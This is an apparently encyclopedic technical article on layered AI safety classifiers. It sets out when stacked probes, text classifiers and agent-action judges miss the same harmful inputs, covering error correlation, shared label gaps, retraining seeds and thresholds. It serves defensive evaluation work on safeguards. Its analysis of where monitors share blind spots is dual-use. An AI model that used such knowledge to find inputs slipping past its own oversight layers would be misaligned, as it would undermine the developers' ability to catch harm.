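# Classifier diversity without splitting the training data

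## Layered safety classifiers and what independence of their errors means

In AI safety, classifier diversity is the degree to which the classifiers guarding a language model fail on different inputs. A safety classifier is a model that reads a user's prompt, the language model's reply or the whole exchange and estimates how likely that text is to be harmful. Developers often use several classifiers with one language model because another may catch an attack that one misses. Adding classifiers helps only to the extent that they miss different attacks, since an attack that all of them miss still gets through.

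A developer can try to make the classifiers fail on different inputs by training each one on a separate part of the labelled data, but each then has less data to learn from. Other methods train every classifier on the whole dataset and vary the decision threshold, the training loss, the architecture, the form of the input or the training task. The value of any of these methods depends on how much independent errors would help, which depends on how the developer combines the classifiers' verdicts.

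### Scores, thresholds and two ways of stacking

A safety classifier gives each case a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold chosen by the developer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set up Google's probes this way. A probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations instead of text, and a score above the threshold triggers a safeguard in place of ordinary generation. A classifier can err by letting a harmful case through (a miss) or by blocking a harmless one (a false alarm). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

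Each classifier in a stack is a layer. In a veto stack, a flag from any layer blocks the input, so a harmful input has to get past all of them. In an escalation cascade, a flag from the first layer only sends the input to another layer, usually a larger and more accurate one, which decides. Any input the first layer does not flag goes straight through, so a single miss there lets a harmful input through. Medical statisticians have long studied the same arrangements for pairs of diagnostic tests, where the veto stack corresponds to the OR rule and the cascade to the AND rule. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, point out that under the AND rule, a patient with a false negative on the first test never takes the second, however sensitive it is.

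The main reason to build a cascade is to save money. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) shows that running two tests one after the other gives the same accuracy as running both at once, with fewer tests. Under the AND rule, only people who test positive need the second test, while under the OR rule, only people who test negative need it, which is nearly everybody when the disease is rare. Most traffic to a language model is harmless, so the expensive layer has to check very little of it in a cascade but almost all of it in a veto stack.

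*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade built for production at the AI company Anthropic. A probe screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier. The whole system refuses only 0.05% of traffic. The probe's threshold can be this low because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. After escalation, the final score still gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. Kramár and colleagues combine a cascade with a veto by using two thresholds. An input passes if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, is flagged by the probe alone if the score is above the upper one, and goes to a language model if the score is in between.

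### The joint miss rate

Take two layers with miss rates m₁ and m₂, measured on harmful inputs. The joint miss rate, the share of harmful inputs that both let through, is

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + φ √( m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂) )

Here φ (phi) is the error correlation, which is the correlation coefficient between two indicators, each equal to 1 when its layer misses the input and 0 otherwise. The formula is exact because a correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The covariance of the indicators is the joint miss rate minus m₁m₂, and each indicator has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). Rearranging gives the formula above. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses the same identity for stacked safeguards, on the condition that both layers judge the same input, so the formula doesn't apply when one safeguard alters the prompt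 before the next one reads it.

Suppose each layer misses 10% of harmful inputs. The square root is then 0.09, and the two kinds of stack behave as follows.

| Error correlation φ | Harm passing a veto stack | Harm passing an escalation cascade |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.190 |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.163 |
| 0.6 | 0.064 | 0.136 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

In a veto stack, any layer can block content on its own. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful content and their errors are independent, adding the second layer cuts the miss rate tenfold, to 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second layer catches only 36% of what the first misses, and at a correlation of 1 it catches none of it. Each 0.1 reduction in the correlation lowers the joint miss rate by 0.9 percentage points.

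The top row shows the lowest possible correlation. Because a joint miss rate cannot be negative, two classifiers with the same miss rate m, where m is at most one half, cannot have a correlation below −m/(1 − m), as *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (2017) sets out. At m = 0.10, that limit is about −0.11. Most of the available gain comes from reaching independence, since lowering the correlation from 0.6 to 0 cuts the joint miss rate by 5.4 percentage points, and a training method that makes the errors negatively correlated can cut it by at most one more. For grave harms, a developer may well want that last point, because it is the difference between both classifiers missing one harmful input in a hundred and missing none.

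φ also has a ceiling, which is below 1 when the layers' miss rates differ, and this makes it easy to misread. Suppose one layer misses 10% and the other 2%, and the weaker layer misses everything the better one misses. The weaker layer then adds nothing to a veto stack, but φ is only 0.43. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, reject φ as a measure of dependence for this reason. In their example, which uses data on vaccination and survival from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, φ is 0.23, while two measures that reach 1 under perfect dependence are 0.83 and 0.86. This objection matters less for a veto stack, because the quantity of interest is the joint miss rate, which can be calculated exactly from φ and the layers' miss rates. But φ is hard to interpret when it is reported without those rates.

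With more than two layers, pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how many harmful inputs get past all of them. Three layers that each miss 10% of harmful inputs let 0.1% through if their errors are fully independent. But if all three miss the same 1% of harmful inputs and no two share any other misses, each pair has a correlation of exactly zero, yet the three together let 1% through, the same as any two of them would.

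### Why misses and false alarms need separate correlations

The right-hand column of the table shows the opposite pattern. A harmful input passes a cascade if either layer misses it, so the share that passes is m₁ + m₂ minus the joint miss rate, and overlapping misses reduce it. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second becomes more sensitive among people whom the first found positive and less sensitive among those whom it found negative. This helps a cascade, which uses its second layer only on inputs that the first has flagged, but hurts a veto stack, which needs the second layer to catch harmful inputs that the first has not flagged.

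Diversity between the layers of a cascade reduces false alarms, because the cascade blocks a harmless input only if both layers flag it. Suppose the first layer flags 5% of harmless inputs and the second would flag 1% if it saw them all. The cascade blocks 0.05% of harmless inputs if the two layers err independently, but 1% if the first layer also flags everything the second flags by mistake. With fewer false alarms, a developer can lower the thresholds and so miss fewer harmful inputs. But however diverse the layers are, the second can't catch a harmful input that the first has already passed. This is why Cunningham and colleagues, in an earlier two-stage version, set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their internal red-teaming examples (attacks written by people hired to break the system).

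In a veto stack, the layers' false alarms should coincide. Two layers that each flag 1% of harmless inputs together block 1.99% of them if their errors are independent, but 1% if they flag the same ones. Fanshawe and colleagues therefore use one correlation for patients with the disease and another for patients without it. In their example, two tests each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.901. As both correlations rise from 0 to 0.75, the sensitivity of the OR rule falls from 0.990 to 0.922 and its specificity rises from 0.811 to 0.878.

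Their real data give less support for a second opinion. Patients with symptoms took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test missed one of ten cancers, and the repeat missed the same one. The correlation between the two tests was 0.667 among patients with cancer and 0.479 among the rest, and the repeat added 48 false positives among 1,299 patients without cancer. Ten cancers are far too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but two layers that are nearly the same classifier could show the same pattern, with the second adding false positives without catching anything the first missed.

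A correlation computed over harmful and harmless inputs together can be badly misleading. If two layers each catch 90% of harmful inputs and flag 0.1% of harmless ones, with independent errors within each group, their flags will still correlate at about 0.82 on a test set that is half harmful, only because both layers track the label.

### Why every layer should keep the whole dataset

Dividing the labelled data between layers may lower φ, but it tends to raise m₁ and m₂, which can increase the joint miss rate. If two layers trained on all the data each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.6, their joint miss rate under the identity is 6.4%. If halving the data doubled each layer's miss rate to 20%, the correlation would have to fall below 0.15 for the veto stack to miss less than 6.4%.

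Those numbers are only an illustration, but there is evidence for the same conclusion. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) cites a 2020 finding by Nixon and colleagues that ensembles of deep networks trained on subsets of the data were no more accurate than one network trained on all of it. Coverage matters as well as quantity. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes generalised broadly only with both a suitable architecture and training data from diverse distributions, so a layer whose share of the data lacked multi-turn attacks, for example, would probably be weak against them. But a very small classifier with plentiful data might lose little from a split. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on roughly a quarter of their exchange data and found that more examples did not improve it.

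### Four things called diversity

People who say that a stack is diverse may mean any of four things, and only one of them enters the formula.

People who call layered classifiers independent may mean that their designs differ, as with a probe and a fine-tuned language model. Different designs are a reason to hope for independent errors, but they don't measure whether the errors are independent. Classifiers with different designs can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for almost any classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed object that people who recommend stacking safeguards usually base their case on how different the mechanisms look.

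People who describe two layers' errors as independent may instead mean that the layers disagree, which is measured by the share of inputs on which they decide differently. Disagreement grows with the error rates as well as with independence. Two layers that each miss 2% of harmful inputs, independently, disagree on 3.9% of them. Two layers that each miss 30%, with an error correlation of 0.5, disagree on 21% and together let 19.5% through. The second pair disagrees more but is a much worse stack. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measure this kind of disagreement as "error inconsistency", the share of test images on which exactly one of two models is right. They mostly compare models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, which removes much of the distortion caused by differing error rates.

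A low correlation between two classifiers' scores does not establish that their errors are independent. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two classifiers rank the exchanges, was lower between their probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers. They infer that the probe's errors are more independent. This is plausible, but misses depend only on which harmful inputs score below the threshold, so two classifiers could rank the exchanges they flag quite differently and still miss the same few harmful ones. The researchers' stronger evidence is that averaging the scores of the probe and the text classifier substantially lowered the success rate of attacks compared with either alone, and did so by more than averaging two text classifiers. That result is for averaged scores, not for a system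 in which either classifier can block an exchange on its own.

The formula requires a low error correlation (φ) between the layers' misses, measured only on harmful inputs and at the thresholds the developer will use.

### How loosely diversity statistics track accuracy

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, tested whether ten diversity statistics can predict the performance of a group of classifiers. The statistics included error correlation, disagreement and double fault, which is the share of inputs that both members of a pair get wrong. They first simulated teams of three, five or nine classifiers that voted by majority. Within each team, all members had about the same accuracy and all pairs had about the same dependence. In these teams, every statistic closely tracked the team's gain over its best member, with rank correlations between 0.94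 and 0.99.

The relationship between diversity and accuracy weakened once the pairs of classifiers in a team could differ. Kuncheva and Whitaker enumerated all 563 possible teams of three classifiers that are each right on 18 of 30 objects. For most of the diversity statistics, the rank correlation with the accuracy of the majority vote dropped to about 0.52. In one team, the errors were slightly negatively correlated on average, yet the majority was right only 57% of the time, less often than any single member. They also tested 14,700 teams of three real classifiers, trained on a breast cancer dataset with ten features divided among the members. Across several ways of combining the outputs, the correlations between the statistics and the gain over the best member ranged from 0 to 0.47 in absolute value. They concluded that there is good reason to build diverse classifiers, but that the problem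 of measuring diversity usefully remained unsolved.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) write in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that there is still no agreed measure of diversity for classification. They show that when predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the effect of diversity depends on the distribution of labels. They advise trading diversity off against the quality of the individual models rather than maximising it.

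This weakens the case for measuring φ between safety layers less than it might seem. Kuncheva and Whitaker mostly studied majority votes among three or more members of varying accuracy, counted both kinds of error together, and tested whether a single statistic could predict a gain that was often small. Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten statistics on two benchmark datasets and found that only two correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of the vote. These were the double fault and a measure of how unevenly a team's errors spread over the inputs. On harmful inputs, the double fault of two layers is the rate at which both miss, which in a two-layer veto stack is the failure rate itself rather than a predictor of it. A developer can measure this rate directly on a labelled test set, then use φ to separate the part caused by shared blind spots from the part that two weak but independent layers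 would have let through anyway.

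## How much two classifiers trained on the same labels must share

Two classifiers can fail on the same inputs even when nothing is copied between them. Engineers of safety-critical software ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they had separate teams write the same program and ran the versions side by side, hoping they would fail on different inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained why programs written by independent teams can still be expected to fail together. The argument applies almost unchanged to classifiers.

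### Why independent training does not give independent misses

Suppose a developer trains the same classifier thousands of times on the same data and changes only the random seed, which sets the starting values of some weights and the order of the training examples. Harmful inputs will vary in how many of these classifiers miss them, from almost none to most. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a classifier trained this way misses it. Eckhardt and Lee defined the same quantity for a population of programmers and called it the intensity of coincident errors.

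The average miss rate m of one classifier is the mean of θ(x) over harmful inputs. For any single input, two classifiers with unrelated seeds miss independently, so both miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all harmful inputs gives

joint miss rate = mean of θ² = m² + Var(θ)

because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Independent misses would give m² alone, so Var(θ) is the price of sharing a method. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every harmful input is equally difficult. Dividing it by m(1 − m) gives the error correlation φ.

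Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same one, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails makes the second condition more likely. In the same way, a miss by one classifier is evidence that the input is hard, which raises the chance that the next classifier misses it too.

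Even when the miss rate is low, failures can be far from independent, because the departure from independence depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, not on its average. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on two inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs then fails about a hundred times less often than a single program, whereas under independence it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five needed under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had to make up these difficulty values because nobody had measured any.

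The best-known experiment on the question came a year later, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A majority vote of three versions was still, on average, about ten times as reliable as a single version, but some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions. The formula likewise describes the average pair that a method produces, so a developer who has two particular classifiers still has to test them together.

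For classifiers, an input's difficulty also depends on the training data. If every layer learns from the same dataset, an accidental gap in that dataset makes the same inputs hard for all of them. The one real advantage of splitting the data is that layers trained on separately collected data would have different accidental gaps.

### What a second method can change

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x). For a given input the two classifiers still miss independently, so both miss it with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and the average over harmful inputs is

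joint miss rate = m_A m_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance that replaces the variance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and both layers then miss the same input less often than independent layers would.

It is unclear whether negative correlation occurs in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report two attempts to calculate the correlation between difficulty functions from experimental data. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. There is also a general reason to expect a positive value. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which applies the model to AI systems that write and check software, Ghanem (2026) notes that the covariance cannot be negative if both difficulties rise with a common underlying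 difficulty. For example, a heavily disguised request is probably harder than a plain one for nearly any classifier. Small changes of method may not help much either. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures.

Still, a mixed pair is a safe choice when the two methods are equally good. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, the joint miss rate of a mixed pair is never above the average of the joint miss rates for a pair of A classifiers and a pair of B classifiers. If one method is much weaker, though, the mixed pair can be worse than two classifiers built by the better method. Littlewood and colleagues add that two individually inferior methods can make the best pair if their difficulties differ enough.

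Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to spread several methods over a larger stack. If the methods are equally good, a veto stack works best when it uses all of them as evenly as possible. For example, with five layers and methods A, B and C, a 2-2-1 split beats a 3-1-1 split. No such rule holds for majority votes, where mixing methods can make the system worse.

### A worked example

Suppose 90% of harmful inputs have a difficulty of 0.02 and the other 10% have a difficulty of 0.82. A classifier then misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10% of all harmful inputs. A second method has the same two difficulty levels in the same proportions, but different inputs may be hard for it.

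| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint miss rate | Error correlation φ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.068 | 0.64 |
| Half | 0.036 | 0.28 |
| One in ten | 0.010 | 0 |
| None | 0.004 | −0.07 |

The first row also describes two classifiers built by the same method with different seeds. Nearly all of their joint misses come from the hard tenth of inputs, which contributes 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.067 to the joint miss rate, while the easy inputs contribute less than 0.001. Differences between the two methods on easy inputs therefore hardly affect the joint miss rate. For the misses to be independent, no more than one in ten of the inputs that are hard for one classifier can be hard for the other, which is the overlap expected by chance.

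In the last row, every input that is hard for one method is easy for the other. Only 0.4% of harmful inputs get past both layers, compared with 1% if the layers' misses were independent.

Adding more seeds of one method lowers the joint miss rate slowly. On a hard input, each extra layer has only an 18% chance of catching what the others missed, so a veto stack needs twelve extra layers to bring the joint miss rate below 1%, and all twelve would add false alarms. Two independent layers would be enough to reach 1%.

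Debugging can also change the overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the difficulty model to programs that improve through testing, and examines a trade-off in which testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Developers who patch every layer against the same newly found attacks face a similar trade-off, because each layer misses fewer attacks but the remaining ones may be those that no layer can catch.

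### The floor set by shared labels

Some harmful inputs may have a difficulty close to 1 for every method that learns from the same labels. Annotators may have marked such inputs as harmless, or the dataset may contain nothing like them. Let s be the share of harmful inputs that every layer misses for these reasons. If two layers each have a total miss rate of m and their misses on the remaining inputs are independent, then

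joint miss rate = s + (m − s)² / (1 − s)

Suppose each of two layers misses m = 10% of inputs, including a shared s = 4% that both always miss. Each layer then misses 6.25% of the remaining inputs, and if those misses are independent, both miss 0.39% of them. Adding the shared 4% gives a joint miss rate of about 4.4%, more than four times the 1% that full independence would give, and φ is 0.375. If s were 1%, the joint miss rate would be 1.8%. Adding or improving layers can remove the other misses, but the stack will still miss at least 4% of inputs as long as s stays at 4%.

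The calculation assumes that every layer misses all of these inputs. That assumption is less likely to hold for gaps in the data than for wrong labels.

The labels do not determine how a classifier will treat inputs unlike any in the dataset. Two classifiers can fit the training data equally well yet treat a new kind of attack differently. A veto stack can benefit from this difference without anyone knowing which layer is right, but it will also raise more false alarms on unfamiliar harmless inputs. Some diversity penalties use unlabelled inputs to make classifiers disagree on inputs unlike the training data.

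A classifier that starts from a pretrained language model also has a lot of knowledge that didn't come from the labels. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Fine-tuning it on 500 randomly chosen examples brought it within 3% of the performance of a model fine-tuned on the full dataset. Much of its ability probably came from pretraining, so it may catch attacks that are missing from the labelled data. But 500 random examples can cover the common kinds of harm, so the result is weak evidence that the classifier would catch kinds missing from the full dataset. If all the layers start from similar pretrained models, they may also have similar gaps.

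Consistently wrong labels are a harder problem. If annotators mislabel one attack in fifty at random, the same kind of attack still appears many times with the correct label, and a classifier that does not memorise individual examples will usually learn the correct pattern. But if the annotation guidelines leave out a whole kind of harm, examples of it will be consistently mislabelled, and a method that learns well from the labels will learn the mistake. Ghanem makes a similar point about software, that checks which only compare a program with its specification cannot catch an error in the specification. A layer can resist consistently wrong labels only by relying on something else, such as its pretraining, and training on those labels pushes it towards the mistake.

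Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, distinguish errors caused by noise in the data from errors caused by not knowing which model is right. They argue that equally accurate classifiers share the first kind of error but disagree on the second. In their synthetic illustration, two 80%-accurate classifiers disagree on 29% of points, so both are wrong on 5.5%, not far above the 4% that independent errors would give. Two classifiers trained on the same labels can therefore make nearly independent errors in principle. The argument assumes that the classifiers are flexible enough to fit the true pattern. If they are not, they may agree on a wrong answer because none of them can represent the right one.

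A test set may fail to reveal the floor. If the same annotators label the test data under the same guidelines, they will mark the same harmful inputs as harmless, and the miss rate will not include these inputs. Random labelling errors can instead raise the measured φ, because a harmless input labelled harmful counts as a joint miss when both layers correctly let it through. To estimate the floor, a developer needs people to relabel some of the inputs that every layer passed, preferably under independently written guidelines. Alotaibi and Ahmed list benchmark construction and the shared grader among the rival explanations for correlation between safeguards, and separate the part due to difficulty in their own measurements.

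### What changing the seed achieves

The simplest way to get a second classifier is to train the first one again with a new seed. The error correlation between the two is the seed baseline. A more elaborate diversity method is worth using only if it achieves a lower correlation without raising the miss rates too much.

The most detailed evidence comes from classifiers of toxic text. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a RoBERTa language model 40 times on 4,601 human-labelled statements from the ToxiGen dataset. The model had about 355 million parameters, and other researchers had already adapted it to detect toxic language. Only the seed differed between runs, which changed the initial weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training data. They kept the 35 classifiers whose training error was close to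 that of a published classifier or better. They repeated the experiment on 100,000 comments from the Jigsaw dataset, using a smaller RoBERTa model with about 124 million parameters, and kept 16 of 20 classifiers.

Gomez and colleagues tested both groups on four datasets of toxic and harmless text. They report arbitrariness and pairwise disagreement for each group. Arbitrariness is the share of texts that at least two classifiers in the group label differently. Pairwise disagreement is the share that two classifiers label differently, averaged over all pairs.

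| Training data | Classifiers kept | Arbitrariness | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 35 | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| Jigsaw | 16 | 23.9% | 6.9% |

Gomez and colleagues summarise the first measure by saying that the seed can change the decision on about 30% of texts. Arbitrariness grows with the number of classifiers, so this figure doesn't mean that retraining a classifier produces a very different one. Suppose each classifier has a 5% chance of flagging a certain text. Two classifiers will disagree about it 9.5% of the time, but among 35 classifiers there is an 83% chance that at least one will differ from the rest. On the texts where the ToxiGen classifiers split, the typical split was about 86% to 14%. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a 2026 study of models that predict reoffending, similarly finds that what matters is how far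 the models' predictions overlap, not how many different models exist.

Pairwise disagreement is the more useful figure for a two-layer stack, but it does not show that the misses are independent either, because it leaves out the texts that both classifiers get wrong. On the ToxiGen test set, the retrained classifiers were wrong on 15% of texts on average, and two of them disagreed on 6.8%. Exactly one classifier is wrong whenever two disagree, so both were wrong on about 11.6% of texts (15% minus half of 6.8%). If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 2.25%. When one classifier was wrong, another with a different seed was also wrong about 77% of the time, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.73.

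That correlation covers toxic and harmless texts together, so it could be inflated if the classifiers made many more errors on one group than on the other, but such a difference cannot explain most of it. About 42% of ToxiGen's texts are toxic. If errors were independent within each group, two classifiers with an error rate of 15% would disagree on at least 19% of texts, however the errors were divided between misses and false alarms. The actual classifiers disagreed on 6.8%. The correlation for misses alone could still be somewhat higher or lower than 0.73. If it were 0.73 for two safety layers that each miss 10% of harmful inputs, adding the second layer would lower the miss rate only from 10% to 7.6%.

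At least in this case, new seeds did even less to make the classifiers generalise differently on text unlike the training data. The published ToxiGen classifier was right on 83% of the ToxiGen test set but only 58% of DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers. Disagreement between the retrained classifiers rose only from 6.8% to 8.4%. If they were about as accurate as the published one, two of them would both be wrong on roughly 38% of DynaHate.

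Ambiguity in the texts explains only some of the disagreement between classifiers. Gomez and colleagues found that the classifiers disagreed more often on texts that annotators had also disagreed about, although training had not shown them which texts those were. But the classifiers also disagreed on texts that every annotator had labelled the same way.

### Evidence from language models

Toxicity classifiers of this kind are small by current standards, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how often two language-model safety classifiers that differ only in their seed miss the same harmful inputs. The nearest figure comes from language models that judge which of two answers is better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained two versions of a Qwen model as judges, changing only the training seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of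 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second version to a panel of judges contributed as much independent evidence as 0.11 of an extra judge.

This correlation is much lower than the one for the toxicity classifiers, but it does not mean that language models make better stacks. In a related comparison by Hossain and colleagues, the trained judges chose the right answer only 62% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. When a judge is close to guessing, many inputs have a difficulty near one half, and chance errors do not coincide much. An accurate safety classifier probably makes fewer chance errors, and its remaining misses may be mostly on inputs that are hard under any seed. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points in this direction for medical images, finding that larger models produced fewer conflicting predictions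 when the extra capacity improved their accuracy. Some of that decline is expected, though, because classifiers that make fewer errors can disagree on fewer inputs.

It also matters whether the seed changes in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that refuse requests rather than classifiers. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model complied with nearly the same harmful prompts, while those from separate pretraining runs on the same data differed noticeably. A developer who repeats only the fine-tuning may therefore get a higher seed baseline than one who also repeats the pretraining.

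Recent studies of safety classifiers report results for several seeds, but usually only as overall scores. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trained a language-model classifier with three seeds on each of three safety datasets and found that its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, generally varied little. Two classifiers with identical F1 scores can miss the same inputs or entirely different ones, so a stable score does not determine φ. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) measured how consistently fine-tuned language models treat individual inputs and found significant variation between seeds, but it used general language tests rather than safety data.

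Classifiers with similar overall scores can also have different false-alarm rates, which matters when measuring the baseline. *TRACE* (2026) tested a detector of harmful replies with three seeds, which also changed how the detector's data were divided. On one dataset, its F1 score stayed close to 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.004, but its false-alarm rate averaged 3.5% with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, even though the threshold was always 0.5. Two classifiers trained this way may therefore differ partly because one is stricter than the other. To find out whether a new seed has changed which attacks a classifier misses, a developer should first adjust the thresholds so that both classifiers have the same false-alarm rate.

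## Setting different decision thresholds

Changing a classifier's threshold takes even less work than changing its seed, because the developer doesn't have to train anything. But in a veto stack, two copies of one classifier with different thresholds give no more protection than the stricter copy alone. They still look diverse by the usual statistics, because they disagree on some inputs and the φ between their misses is below 1.

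### Two thresholds on one score

Suppose two layers use the same score, but one flags inputs above 0.3 and the other flags only inputs above 0.6. Any input the first layer misses scores 0.3 or less, so the second layer misses it too, and their errors are nested. A veto stack of the two blocks exactly what the 0.3 layer would block alone, and an escalation cascade blocks exactly what the 0.6 layer would block alone.

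Suppose the more sensitive layer misses 5% of harmful inputs and the other misses 10%. Their joint miss rate is 5%, the same as for the more sensitive layer alone. They disagree on 5% of harmful inputs, and φ is 0.69. This φ is slightly below the 0.73 estimated earlier for toxicity classifiers retrained with a new seed, so a developer who looked only at φ would wrongly conclude that moving a threshold works better than retraining. The table compares this pair with two others that match it on one of the two statistics.

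| Pair | Miss rates | Disagreement | φ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, two thresholds | 5% and 10% | 5% | 0.69 | 5% |
| Two scores, same disagreement | 5% and 5% | 5% | 0.47 | 2.5% |
| Two scores, same φ | 5% and 5% | 3% | 0.69 | 3.5% |

A second layer can halve the misses or leave them unchanged at the same level of disagreement, and it can remove 30% of them or none at the same φ. Moving the thresholds further apart makes the pair whose second layer adds nothing look even more diverse. If the two layers miss 1% and 20% of harmful inputs, they disagree on 19% of those inputs and φ drops to 0.20, but the second layer still catches nothing that the first misses.

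The reason is the ceiling on φ described earlier. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the formula for two layers with miss rates m₁ ≤ m₂:

highest possible φ = √( m₁(1 − m₂) / (m₂(1 − m₁)) )

Nested errors always reach this ceiling, which is 0.69 for miss rates of 5% and 10%, so dividing φ by its ceiling gives 1 for a nested pair. A simpler test is to count the harmful inputs that each layer catches and the other misses. A layer with a count of zero is redundant in a veto stack.

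More elaborate rules for combining the verdicts don't help either. Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar prove this in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* for any number of classifiers whose flags are nested, provided that the evidence of harm gets stronger as more of them flag. The best a developer can do is use one of the classifiers or pick between two at random.

### What a threshold changes when the scores differ

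Two different scorers can each catch inputs that the other misses, and the thresholds then affect how much the pair gains. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) separates the effect of the thresholds from the dependence between the scores by using a copula, a function that describes how two scores depend on each other once only their ranks matter. Applied to harmful inputs, this gives

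joint miss rate = C(m₁, m₂)

where C is the copula of the two scores. The developer chooses m₁ and m₂ by setting the thresholds, but C stays the same until someone changes a scorer. φ depends on all three.

For example, suppose the two scores on harmful inputs are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, and both layers have the same miss rate.

| Miss rate of each layer | φ | Joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent |
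|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 33% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 3.2% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.13% | 0.01% |

φ falls by almost two thirds across the rows, although every row uses the same scorers. Even when φ is only 0.12, the layers miss the same input 13 times as often as independent layers would.

φ can also move the other way. In the earlier example with a floor, both layers always missed the same 4% of harmful inputs, and φ was 0.375 when each layer missed 10% in total. If the developer lowers both thresholds until each layer misses only 5%, most of the separate misses disappear and the shared ones remain. φ rises to 0.79, although the stack has become slightly better.

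Yang's measurements show how much this matters in practice. They cover layers that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out, including four language models acting as judges. A judge can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review. Counting "review" as a catch is like lowering the judge's threshold. On 560 harmful actions, this choice had a large effect on one pair, a GPT-5.5 judge and a Claude Haiku judge:

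- If "review" counts as a catch, the GPT-5.5 judge misses 8 actions and the Haiku judge also misses 6 of them. φ is 0.25.
- If "review" counts as a miss, the GPT-5.5 judge misses 55 actions and the Haiku judge also misses 31 of them. φ is 0.41.

The first pair is more diverse by φ, but in that pair the Haiku judge catches only a quarter of what the GPT-5.5 judge misses, compared with 44% in the second. Eight misses are too few for a precise estimate, but the verdicts are identical in both cases and only the cut-off differs. Yang reports that the choice of cut-off reversed five of the study's conclusions.

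φ values measured at different operating points are therefore not directly comparable. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the same point about pairs with different miss rates, and some of the safeguards they tested never fired at the chosen threshold, so the φ between them reflected the thresholds and not the mechanisms. A rank correlation between the raw scores doesn't depend on the thresholds, but it is no substitute for the joint miss rate either.

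### The false-alarm budget

A developer can usually tolerate blocking only a certain share of harmless inputs. In a veto stack, every layer adds to that share, except where its false alarms overlap with another layer's. To add a layer without raising the total, the developer has to raise at least one layer's threshold, and that layer will then miss more harmful inputs.

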